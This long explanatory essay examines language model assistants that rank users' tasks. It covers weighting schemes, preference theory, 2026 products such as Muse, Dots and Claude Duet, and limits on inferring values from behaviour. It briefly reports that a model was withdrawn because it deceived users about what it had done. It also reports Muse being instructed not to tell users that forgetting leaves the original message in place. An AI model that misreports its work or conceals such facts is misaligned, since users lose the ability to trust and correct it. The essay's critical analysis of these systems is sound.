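# Delegating the prioritization of personal tasks to language model assistants

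## What a person hands over when an assistant sets their priorities

Language model assistants are programs that do work for a particular user with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Many now read the user's email, calendar and messages to find out what the user has to do, and some also decide what the user should do first. An obligation here means anything a person has to do, answer or attend, whether or not it is on a list. A priority ranking is the order in which a person's obligations get time or attention. It is usually based on urgency, or how soon the person must deal with an obligation, and importance, or how much it matters to them regardless of its deadline.

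Suppose Ruth, a self-employed consultant, has one free morning. A client report is due tomorrow, her son's school play is in three days and his costume is unfinished, and a tax form is due in ten days. Each obligation has an urgency score and an importance score between 0 and 1, and its priority is a weighted sum of the two. The report scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.5 for importance, so with a weight of 0.7 on urgency and 0.3 on importance, its priority is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

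| Obligation | Urgency | Importance | Priority with 0.7 on urgency, 0.3 on importance | Priority with 0.3 on urgency, 0.7 on importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client report | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| School play | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Tax form | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The first pair of weights puts the report first, and the reversed pair puts it last. The deadlines, the client and the child are the same in both columns, so the preference comes from the weights. The report overtakes the tax form once the weight on urgency passes 0.33, and overtakes the play once it passes 0.57, so equal weights put the play first. No choice of weights can put the tax form first, because the play beats it on both scores.

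### Weights that nobody writes down

A language model that prioritizes Ruth's morning tasks usually gives her a ranked list, perhaps with a sentence of justification, but no scores. Anyone who wants to know how much weight it gives each factor has to infer that from its rankings.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample dialogue that illustrates what delegating priorities can look like. It is not evidence about real users, because both speakers were instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One played a worker for whom every task felt urgent. The other offered to rank the tasks by "(deadline+impact)/effort", a rule the worker had not suggested. When given three tasks, it put a bug fix first, citing dependencies, and never worked through the formula.

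The form of a prioritization rule can matter as much as its weights. If the report takes Ruth four hours, the costume two and the tax form one, adding each task's two scores and dividing by its hours gives 0.35 for the report, 0.75 for the costume and 1.1 for the tax form. Dividing by effort therefore puts the tax form first, which no weighting of the two scores could do.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models have weights of this kind. They gave four small models pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and asked each model to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a weight for each attribute to the choices on 400 such problems, using a logistic regression that predicts each choice from a weighted sum of the differences between the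 two options. This is close to the arithmetic in Ruth's table. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems, and a rule with equal weights did clearly worse, so the models did have fairly regular priorities.

Their explanations were less dependable. The attribute a model named matched the one that contributed most under the fitted weights only 61.0% of the time. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were near-ties. Freedman and Toni examined 314 mismatches further and found that hiding the attribute the model had named changed its choice in 36.0% of cases, while hiding the one that contributed most under the fitted weights changed it in 59.2%. The choices involved invented drugs, policies and software packages, so the percentages don't transfer to tasks like Ruth's. Still, if Ruth asks why the assistant put the report first, it may give a reason that had little to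 do with the ranking.

A model also doesn't use neutral weights when it knows nothing about the user. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what several models would pay for each feature of an option when the prompt contained no information about the person choosing. The models gave coherent answers, and generally put less weight on a view than the human participants in an earlier study had. Such weights are model defaults, the priorities a model assigns when it has no specific information, and Ruth's assistant will have one for school plays.

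### The steps of delegation

When a person hands over their priorities, the assistant collects their obligations, infers their preferences, ranks the obligations, and acts on the ranking through reminders or the calendar. The person then reviews the result and corrects it. A single model call can perform the first three steps together, but each can go wrong separately.

A model can help collect tasks because it can read ordinary prose. A conventional to-do list holds only what its owner types in, and *Jagarin* (2026), a design for a phone agent that looks after everyday duties, starts from the observation that nobody types in the date their insurance renews, let alone the best week to start looking for a better quote. A model can find that date in the insurer's email. One participant in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026), a study in which people reshaped their own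 inboxes with AI, built a feature that extracted deadlines from messages and displayed them beside each thread. The assistant can't rank a task it never collects, such as the play if the only trace of it is a paper flyer on Ruth's fridge.

Inferring preferences means estimating what Ruth wants from her words, records and behaviour. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which a system has to infer from behaviour and context. A language model can take in both as text, such as an instruction in the settings or two years of sent mail. But the records often contain little about how much an event matters. A calendar entry that reads "play, 6 pm" gives the time but not the stakes. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), a study of stress messages that a model wrote from university students' calendars,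 participants lost interest when a message got an event wrong or made too much of a low-stakes one.

When ranking tasks, the model can compare unlike things and use facts that a formula has no input for. It can also revise urgency as circumstances change, which matters because a deadline is only a rough guide. In *Jagarin*'s example, a car insurance renewal 45 days away may be urgent today, because competing quotes take time to gather, but a poor use of attention tomorrow, when meetings fill the morning. Ruth's tax form scores 0.3 for urgency, which would be far too low if the form needed a bank statement that takes nine days to arrive.

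The model then acts on the order by writing reminders and filling in fields in the software it controls, which Ruth may or may not notice. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, gives them tools to create, accept and decline calendar events and to add to-do items with a due date and an importance field. When an assistant fills in the importance field, it records its own estimate, and the next program to read that field may have no way to tell that Ruth didn't choose the value. The assistant also has to decide on timing. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that Claude Duet, an experimental service that continues delegated tasks while the user is away, must choose what to advance and when the user's attention is needed.

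Ruth is responsible for reviewing and correcting the order, and the model can explain it and accept changes in plain language. The participant with the deadline feature came back on the second day to make it more accurate and add time estimates. Corrections to a ranking are harder to interpret. "Move the play up" might be a request to change only this morning's order, or to change the weights so that school events always rank above client work.

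### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

All this assumes that Ruth has a preference for the assistant to find. She has at least three candidates, and they disagree.

Her stated preference is what she says she wants. When she set up the assistant, she wrote that family comes first, which puts the play on top. Her revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants. She answers clients within the hour and finished the last costume at midnight, after her client work, which puts the report on top. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after thinking it over. On a quiet Sunday, she might well decide to do the tax form first because it takes an hour, she was fined for filing last year's late, and she knows she'll otherwise leave it until the ninth day.

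Economists have long studied such gaps, mostly in decisions about money. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of surveyed employees said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of them planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Employees' behaviour was also an unreliable guide to what they wanted. At four firms that changed the default for joining a savings plan, 25% to 43% of employees had enrolled six months after being hired when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when they had to opt out. Their wishes about retirement probably hadn't changed that much.

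Putting things off makes the trouble worse, because one person's behaviour can then support opposite conclusions about what they want. An example from Beshears and colleagues fits the tax form. Suppose doing the form brings Ruth 4 units of tedium and, a day later, 6 units of relief, and that she counts anything that isn't happening today at half its value. A week ahead, the form is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, so she schedules it. On the day, it is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she postpones it. Her calendar is now evidence that she wants to do the form, although her record of completed tasks suggests otherwise.

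*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) examines choices between urgent tasks and important ones. According to Medical Xpress (2018), a time limit can lead people to do an unimportant chore before an essential one without a good reason, such as the chore being easier or paying off sooner. An assistant that learned from such choices would give urgency more weight than the user might defend. The choices also leave the user's goals uncertain, because many different sets of goals can make the same behaviour optimal, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) notes. In Ruth's table, for example, doing the report first one morning is consistent with every urgency weight above 0.57.

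Relying on what she says she wants also has problems. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given a person's past choices predicted 74% of their later ones, and an agent given the written instructions predicted 71%. The instructions worked better for about a quarter of people. When participants picked which agent should act for them, they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. The gap is small, and choosing between lotteries is very different from making decisions about school plays. The experiment also judged the agents by how well they predicted behaviour, so it can't show which source comes closer to what people would endorse on reflection.

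Ruth's reflective preferences have perhaps the best claim to be what she "really" wants, but they are the hardest to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the related idea of "ideally considered" preferences, which a person would have after deliberating thoroughly while calm and fully informed, and notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine what they would be. They may not exist until somebody deliberates. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people in new contexts form preferences by reflecting and rarely have them ready beforehand. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held the same view about weights, writing that the process of deciding is "not one of discovering such precise weights but of assigning them". If he was right, Ruth may have no weight of 0.7 for an assistant to estimate, and the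 assistant assigns some of the weights itself when it ranks her morning tasks.

Writers on AI alignment disagree about what should follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Beshears and colleagues would give self-reports "some standing" without taking them at face value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that if preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which layer has authority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that some options may seem incomparable, in which case a good assistant would recognize that the choice is hard. "The user's preference" is ambiguous regardless of the technology, since a human secretary who had worked for Ruth for ten years would also have to decide which of her preferences to follow.

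### Doing the task and deciding that it comes first

Ruth could ask the assistant to fill in the tax form, which would delegate a task. If she instead let it decide whether she spends this morning on the form, she would be delegating a decision about her time.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. Several of the task characteristics it lists distinguish Ruth's two requests. One is verifiability. She can check a completed form against her receipts, but to check a ranking properly she has to go through her obligations and rank them herself, which is the job she was trying to hand over. Another is subjectivity, or how far success depends on preference. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect a human to specify the values and give repeated feedback. A third is reversibility,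 or whether the effects of a task can be undone. Ruth can dismiss a reminder in a second, but if the assistant accepts a client dinner on the night of the play and she finds out the next day, it is too late to correct the mistake.

People seem to treat execution and decision as separate matters. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. They also valued doing some activities for their own sake. Ruth may want to sew the costume herself, even if she does it badly, and still welcome help finding the time. The study suggests letting users delegate execution while setting points at which the assistant must stop for approval.

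In practice the two are hard to separate because instructions are short. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people who delegate a task to an agent also hand over considerable discretion about how to do it, since a request in everyday language never settles every detail. They surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents about how agents depart from what people expect, and the failures users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If Ruth types "help me get through today", she has asked for help with the work but hasn't specified the order. The assistant has to start somewhere, and if it opens the client report, it has already made the client's work the morning's priority.

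## What assistants in use in 2026 read, rank and do

Four companies launched or expanded assistants for personal tasks between 8 September and 17 November 2026. Meta released Muse, OpenAI released Dots, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, and Google made Tasks in Gemini free in six countries. Muse, Dots and Duet are proactive assistants, which contact the user or act without waiting for a prompt each time, so they have to decide which of the user's obligations to message them about.

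The assistants serve different customers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* presents an agent for everyone, free for most uses, that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. At first, only adults in the United States could use it, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Dots requires a paid ChatGPT plan, and OpenAI extended it to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Duet has the narrowest audience. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app for professionals and small-business owners, with a waitlist that opened first to paying subscribers in the United States.

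*Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had created a Muse agent within roughly six weeks of the launch. Around one in four of them used it on a typical day, which would be some 2.5 million people. The figures cover all uses of Muse, so they don't show how many people let it prioritize their tasks rather than just order groceries.

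### What they read, and how often

The user decides which apps an assistant can reach, and that limits what it can rank. Muse users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give each one, so Ruth could let it read her email without letting it send any. Meta says Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions when it sends out dinner invitations. A passing remark about a costume might therefore be enough to put the play on Ruth's list, and one about learning Italian might be enough to add that too.

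OpenAI calls each user's assistant a dot. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory, the stored notes about a user that an assistant retrieves and adds to its input. It can also connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that when the user isn't working with a dot, it reads the connected apps with tools that can't change anything. OpenAI calls this "proactive research". Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

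Anthropic's web page *Claude Duet* advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for the product, including ones for Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and the accounting program QuickBooks. Duet also inherits the memory of the user that Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, already has. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, people can edit or delete any item in that memory, and topics such as health or beliefs are left out unless the user chooses to include them. This default protects privacy but probably makes the ranking less accurate. An assistant whose notes leave out the user's illness or faith may treat a hospital scan, or a Friday evening kept free for worship, like any other appointment.

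Google already runs the email and calendar services that its competitors have to connect to. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced deeper integration between Tasks in Gemini and Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Calendar.

How often an assistant checks for new messages also affects whether it catches urgent tasks in time. Duet checks connected accounts every few hours because, according to Shao, background checks count toward the same usage limits as ordinary conversations with Claude, and continual checking would use them up much faster. If Duet checks every four hours, an email that arrives at a random time waits two hours on average, and at most four, before Duet reads it. If the school emails Ruth at 1:05 p.m. that costumes are due at 3, and Duet last checked at 1, it won't see the message until 5, however well it judges urgency.

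Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), an analysis of Muse's internal instructions, found that Muse updates its notes on the user and their contacts every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night.

| Assistant | What it reads | When it works unprompted | What it brings to the user | What it does alone | What waits for approval |
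|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Apps the user connects, such as email; its own notes on the user and their contacts | After the user closes the app; hourly updates to its notes, according to Time | Changes in a task, requests for approval, unprompted suggestions | Makes plans, browses, fills in forms, negotiates | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something |
| Dots | Connected apps; ChatGPT memory | In the background and at scheduled checks | Finished work, forgotten tasks, higher bills, scheduling conflicts | Read-only research, and whatever else the user allows | In OpenAI's examples, sending an invoice and starting a refund request |
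| Duet | Connected apps; Claude's memory | Every few hours, according to Shao, with a brief each morning | The "most important items", finished tasks, decisions | Drafts, forms, checklists, presentations | In Anthropic's example, a payment and an email |

### Approval comes after the ranking

All three companies tell users that they stay in control, and much of that control consists of approval gates, where an assistant must wait for the user's consent before acting. In one of OpenAI's examples, which Reynar recounts, an early tester's dot detected that the tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

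The dot had already read the tester's apps, found that an invoice was missing and selected it to show him before he saw anything. He could refuse to send the invoice, but he couldn't object to the dot leaving out anything else it had read that day. Read-only tools limit the damage an unsupervised assistant can cause, since it can't use them to delete a file or answer an email, but read-only access is all an assistant needs to rank tasks.

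Software makes some of the approvals. Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, beside Muse, and Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into categories, to stop Duet from taking steps the user didn't ask for. Another classifier checks messages for leaks of sensitive information. These safeguards address theft, leaks and overreach, but they wouldn't catch an assistant that ranks the client report above the school play.

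Muse also shows its user a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Ruth could use it to find an email Muse sent in her name. It may be less useful for finding a message that Muse read but did not mention, because there was no action to record.

Some actions imply a ranking. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton. His dot declined a request to appear on a radio show because it conflicted with his schedule. Declining ranked the existing calendar entry above the new request, which is usually sensible. But if the entry was a weekly meeting Newton would happily have skipped, the calendar was a poor guide to what he wanted.

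Proactive assistants also add tasks to the list they rank. In another example from OpenAI, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user now has a decision to make that wasn't on the list, and most people would be glad of it. Of the five everyday examples OpenAI gives, four involve money or a budget and the other is a scheduling conflict. Prices and clashing times are much easier for an assistant to detect in text than the fact that a friend has stopped writing.

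### A sample morning brief

Anthropic illustrates Duet with a morning brief for the owner of a small café company. The company appears to be fictional, so the brief is evidence of what Anthropic thinks a good one looks like, and it can't show how well Duet ranks a real person's obligations. It has five items, in this order:

| Item | What has happened | What Duet has ready | Date or deadline in the item |
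|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A candidate named Jenn has another offer, which is about to expire | Times for all three finalists, and invitations | Today, 6 p.m. |
| Northfield | The other side has marked up a $410,000 renewal and wants 60 days to pay | A summary of the changes | None |
| Chicago location | The health permit needs the owner's approval and $640 | A completed county form | Opening on 14 November |
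| Series A, a round of venture funding | The investors, Harbor, are about to meet | A slide deck with third-quarter figures; two slides need the owner's review | Thursday, 10 a.m. |
| Customers | 27 delivery orders went wrong over the weekend, 19 of them from Valencia | Draft refunds | None |

Duet adds in a later message that the Chicago café opens in 26 days, so the current date is Monday 19 October. The hiring deadline is that evening and ranks first. No simple rule explains the rest of the order. Sorting by date would put Thursday's investor meeting above the café opening. Sorting by money would put the $410,000 renewal well above a candidate's deadline, and probably the funding round above both. Perhaps the permit ranks third because the café can't open without it. The brief gives no reasons, so the owner would have to ask or guess.

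The customers come last in the brief, which is defensible because their refunds are ready and the owner has little left to do. But 19 of the 27 wrong orders (70%) seem to have come from a single branch, and the same problem may recur there tonight. An owner who cared most about customers would start with Valencia, while one who was running out of cash would start with the investors. Either could miss that the order of the items reflects a choice between these priorities, because all five items are true and important.

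The owner sees even less of the work behind the Chicago item. Duet built a checklist of 41 items from the company's last two openings. It classified 33 as done or on track, monitored seven, and showed the owner only one, the permit. If it classified the items correctly, it saved the owner from reading the other 40. But if Chicago requires something that the last two cities didn't, the checklist may not include it, and ranking the 41 items won't reveal the omission.

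After the owner pays for the permit, Duet reports that the espresso machine's installation, one of the things it is watching, has slipped to 10 November, which it calls tight but workable. It has also just asked the county for a health inspection on 6 or 7 November, before the machine is in place. That may be fine, but a person who had opened two cafés might know that inspectors like to see the equipment, and would want to hear about the delay before the assistant picked a date. The sample doesn't show Duet asking for approval before it contacted the county.

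The funding item also leaves something out. When the conversation turns to the investors, Duet reports that their online folder of documents is missing three of its 26 files. It can fetch two itself, but the third, a set of board minutes, needs the owner's sign-off. The brief covered only the two slides. Anthropic describes Duet as built to decide "what needs you" and "what can wait", and the minutes clearly need the owner, with the meeting three days away. A short brief has to omit some things, and people can easily disagree about what to omit, even in an advertisement.

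The permit request also has a payment button marked as expiring in eight minutes. The countdown applies to the payment request, while the café's opening is 26 days off. People tend to pick tasks with a time limit over more important ones (the mere urgency effect), so a countdown like this could draw the owner to the permit first, wherever it stood in the brief.

The confirmation steps in the sample are useful. When the owner tells Duet to send the slide deck to Elena, who works at Harbor, Duet writes the email and asks before sending it. Duet has also added a link the owner didn't request, to a document folder that still lacks the minutes. If the owner reads the draft, they can remove the link.

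A brief like this also depends on honest reports of progress. The owner has to trust that the 33 items are on track, since checking them would take more time than the brief saves. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. A false report of finished work in a coding tool tends to come out when the program fails, but in a morning brief it would move an unfinished obligation to the part of the list that the user never sees.

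All five items concern the business, as expected in a product for business owners. Ruth's work and family messages arrive in one inbox. If she had Duet, her son's costume would have to compete for one of the five places with contracts and invoices, most of which include a date and a sum of money.

### Muse's records of the people in a user's life

How much a message matters often depends on who sent it, and Time found that Muse keeps pages on its users and on the people who come up in their chats or in the messages and emails it reads. People can have a page even if they have never used Muse. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share and what they have argued about, along with "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group.

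The instructions tell Muse to record facts, and also to infer users' goals, including goals they "have not said out loud", and note which kinds of reminder they respond to. One internal example is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Ruth, who finished the last costume at midnight, might well fit that description. But answering at 11 p.m. shows only that she was free to answer, and she may not want Muse to use her evenings to bring up whatever she has put off.

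A Meta spokesperson did not dispute Time's findings. The company replied that Muse remembers what matters most to a user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. Meta also says users control how much access Muse has and can tell it to forget specific things. It doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other people's agents. Muse agents do, however, pass on general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details.

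An assistant with these pages could easily use them to decide whose messages come first, by retrieving the sender's page when a message arrives and adding it to the model's input. Time did not report that Muse does this. Suppose Ruth's biggest client and her son's teacher both write "Can you call me today?" With no other information, the assistant scores each message 0.6 for urgency and 0.5 for importance. If urgency has a weight of 0.7 and importance 0.3, both messages have a priority of 0.57. Suppose the client's page lists two years of contracts and 30 emails this month, and the assistant therefore raises the importance of the client's message to 0.8. Its priority becomes 0.66. The teacher writes once a term, so her page is almost empty and her message stays at 0.57. To match the client's, it would need an urgency score of about 0.73.

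The length of a page mostly reflects how much text passes between two people. Clients produce a lot of it, while Ruth's mother, who phones, and a son who lives in the same house produce almost none. An assistant might correct for this if a page made clear that someone was close family, but most of the text it had would still suggest that the clients mattered more.

A record of a quarrel is even harder to interpret. If Ruth's page on her sister describes an argument about their mother's care, the assistant could rank the sister's next message higher because the matter is important and unresolved, or lower because Ruth has been slow to answer her. Ruth's stated, revealed and reflective preferences may well differ. Her sister cannot know that a page about her is affecting whether Ruth sees her message.

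Ruth is better placed than her sister to find out. Users can open Muse's instructions and session logs in its file browser, which is how Time reviewed them. She could read the page and tell Muse to forget any part she disagrees with. But forgetting doesn't necessarily erase the original message, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. It is unclear whether Muse could learn the same thing again from a message that survives.

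### What the companies haven't published

No company appears to have published how often its assistant's ranking matches the one its users would have chosen. There also seems to be no public data on how often these assistants interrupt people over something trivial or leave out something the user would have wanted to see.

The missing figure on omissions is probably the most important, and it would be hard to obtain from ordinary use. When Duet messages the café owner about something trivial, the owner can complain, and Anthropic could count the complaints. When it leaves out the board minutes, the owner may not notice until the investors ask for them. To measure omissions, a company would need volunteers to go through everything the assistant had read and mark what they would have wanted to know, preferably before they saw the brief. Daily use doesn't measure omissions, because someone may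 open Muse every morning either because it ranks their obligations well or because it has become the only place they look.

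## How an assistant infers priorities from behaviour

Assistants learn from what people do on a phone or computer because people write few instructions, though much of this behaviour, such as opening an assistant every morning, is ambiguous. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier findings that people are reluctant to describe their preferences to a scheduling program unless the process is easy and the benefit clear, or they are required to.

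Ruth's assistant could draw on at least five types of evidence, and each allows more than one reading.

| Evidence | What the assistant might infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | She wrote "family comes first", so school events go on top | She wrote it during setup, with no particular clash in mind |
| Accepted and declined invitations | She accepts most client meetings, so they matter more than the evenings they take up | Declining a client costs her money, and her family doesn't send invitations |
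| Reply times | She answers clients within the hour, so clients come first | Clients ask short questions, while her sister's emails need thought |
| Edits to earlier suggestions | She deleted a reminder to exercise, so exercise doesn't matter to her | The reminder came during a meeting |
| Activity on a device | She spent three hours on the report and ten minutes on the tax form, so the report matters more | She got stuck on the form and gave up |

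An assistant can see whether a person accepted or declined a meeting invitation, but it can't tell from the answer alone which priorities led to it. Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers about how they decide on meetings, and found seven groups of factors, including the meeting's importance and urgency, the person's interest in it, their relationship to the host, and how often the meeting had already been moved. The weight of each factor varied considerably from person to person.

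### The standard choice model

To get from choices to preferences, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip. The standard formula for the probability that a person chooses option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are utilities, numbers that represent how much the person values each option, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter b measures how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. When b is 0, the person picks each option 50% of the time, whatever the utilities are. As b grows, they pick the option they value more almost every time. When b is 1, they pick an option that is better by 1 unit 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 units 88% of the time. The regression that Freedman and Toni fitted to language models' choices has the same form, with each utility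 split into attributes.

An assistant uses the formula in reverse to infer priorities from choices. Suppose client meetings have clashed with family events ten times, and Ruth chose the meeting eight times. A probability of 80% requires b(uA − uB) to equal the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.39. If b is 1, the meetings are worth 1.39 units more to her than the family events. If b is 2, the gap is half that. The choices determine only the product of b and the gap, but the meetings rank higher with either value of b.

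If an assistant's model of a person treats mistakes as random slips, the assistant will infer that the person values whichever option they choose more often. Such a model can't describe someone who usually chooses the option they value less.

Ruth may be one of these people. The account above, which we can call the work hypothesis, is that she values client meetings more than family events by 1.39 units. On the pressure hypothesis, she values family events more by 1 unit, but a client waiting for an answer adds 2.39 units to the pull of the meeting when she decides. The meeting's net pull is −1 + 2.39 = 1.39, so this hypothesis also predicts that she will choose the meeting 80% of the time.

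The usual way to compare two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one divided by its probability under the other. An assistant multiplies its prior odds by this ratio to get its new odds. The work and pressure hypotheses both give a 30% chance of exactly eight meetings in ten clashes, so the ratio is 1. If the assistant began by thinking the work hypothesis three times as likely as the pressure hypothesis, it will still think so after ten clashes or a thousand, because no amount of the same data can separate two hypotheses that predict the same thing. More data usually helps a great deal when the predictions differ. Eight meetings in ten favour either hypothesis by about 7 to 1 over the idea that Ruth tosses a coin, and 80 in 100 favour it by more than 200 million to 1.

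Requests that arrive months ahead, from people in no hurry, might distinguish the two hypotheses. For these, the work hypothesis still predicts that Ruth will choose the meeting 80% of the time, while the pressure hypothesis predicts 27%, because the pressure is gone. If she chose the meeting in only three of ten such clashes, the evidence would favour the pressure hypothesis by about 330 to 1.

That is decisive only if Ruth's choices in advance show her values and her choices on the day show the pressure she is under. A sceptical friend might say the opposite, that it is easy to promise an evening in March and that what Ruth does when March arrives shows what she cares about. The friend has seen the same choices as the assistant but counts different ones as mistakes.

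### Why a complete record of behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They model a person as two unobservable parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1 by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in each situation.

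They then assume that the observer knows π completely and can predict every choice Ruth will ever make. It only has to split her behaviour into what she wants and how well she pursues it.

An assistant can't infer a person's priorities from behaviour alone, because every possible reward function fits that behaviour. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same actions. A user, Ruth, might want nothing and be following a fixed routine. She might want exactly what she does at every moment and be perfect at getting it, or want the reverse and be perfectly bad at getting it. These accounts predict her behaviour as well as the ordinary one, in which she wants some mixture of work and family and pursues it imperfectly.

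An assistant that guesses a person's priorities wrong could lose them a lot of value. This loss, measured against the best that an agent could have done for the person, is called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

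Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but here, surprisingly, that favours absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program contains Ruth's policy, "she wants whatever she does" takes perhaps one more line. The sensible account has to include details of her biases, such as exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts what she would pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Reversing both her wants and her planner takes only two minus signs, so the sensible account and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account must be longer than the absurd ones, but they can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

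Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these, but people evidently have them. For example, almost anyone would agree that Ruth didn't want last year's fine for filing late, even though her own behaviour caused it.

Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, built specific biases into the planner, such as a steep discount on the future, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. This should work for the tax form if Ruth's bias is one the model includes. Another attempt starts with a planner close to the standard choice model and lets it adapt to a person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

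Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, a language model has trained on a vast number of accounts of what people want and regret, many of them presumably by parents who missed a school play. In practice, this probably rules out absurd explanations, such as that Ruth wants the opposite of everything she does. I doubt the model can choose between the work and pressure hypotheses, because even people who know Ruth well could disagree about them. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and in one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

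Asking Ruth would help, but it would still require assumptions. In the formal setup, her words are part of her behaviour. Treating "family comes first" as testimony about her values, and her late nights on client work as a lapse, is therefore also a normative assumption, though a reasonable one.

One of the absurd explanations, that Ruth wants whatever she does, matters in practice. An assistant acts as if it were true when it learns to predict what she will do next and arranges her day to match.

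### Choosing the urgent task for no reason

The experiments on the mere urgency effect are direct evidence against that assumption. Zhu, working with Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee, designed choices in which one task was plainly better, then made the worse one look urgent. In one laboratory experiment described by ScienceAlert, 124 people chose between two tasks that both involved writing product reviews. The reward was three Hershey's Kisses for one task and five for the other, and almost everyone who chose without a deadline took the five.

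A separate group heard that one task would expire in 10 minutes and the other in 24 hours. A computer appeared to assign the rewards at random but always attached the smaller one, three chocolates, to the urgent task. The share of people who chose the smaller reward rose from 13.3% to 31.3%, according to *Mere Urgency Effect*, an issue of the marketing newsletter Why We Buy.

The short deadline gave nobody a reason to hurry. According to Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018), the instructions made clear that the work took only three minutes. People could do only one task, so they couldn't finish the urgent one and then do the better one, and finishing the urgent one didn't unlock any further reward. In other versions, people chose a $20 gift card over a $25 one, or 12 cents over 16. The five experiments also controlled for how certain each payoff was.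 Economists say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Choosing a dominated option is one of the few choices that almost every theory of rationality rules out.

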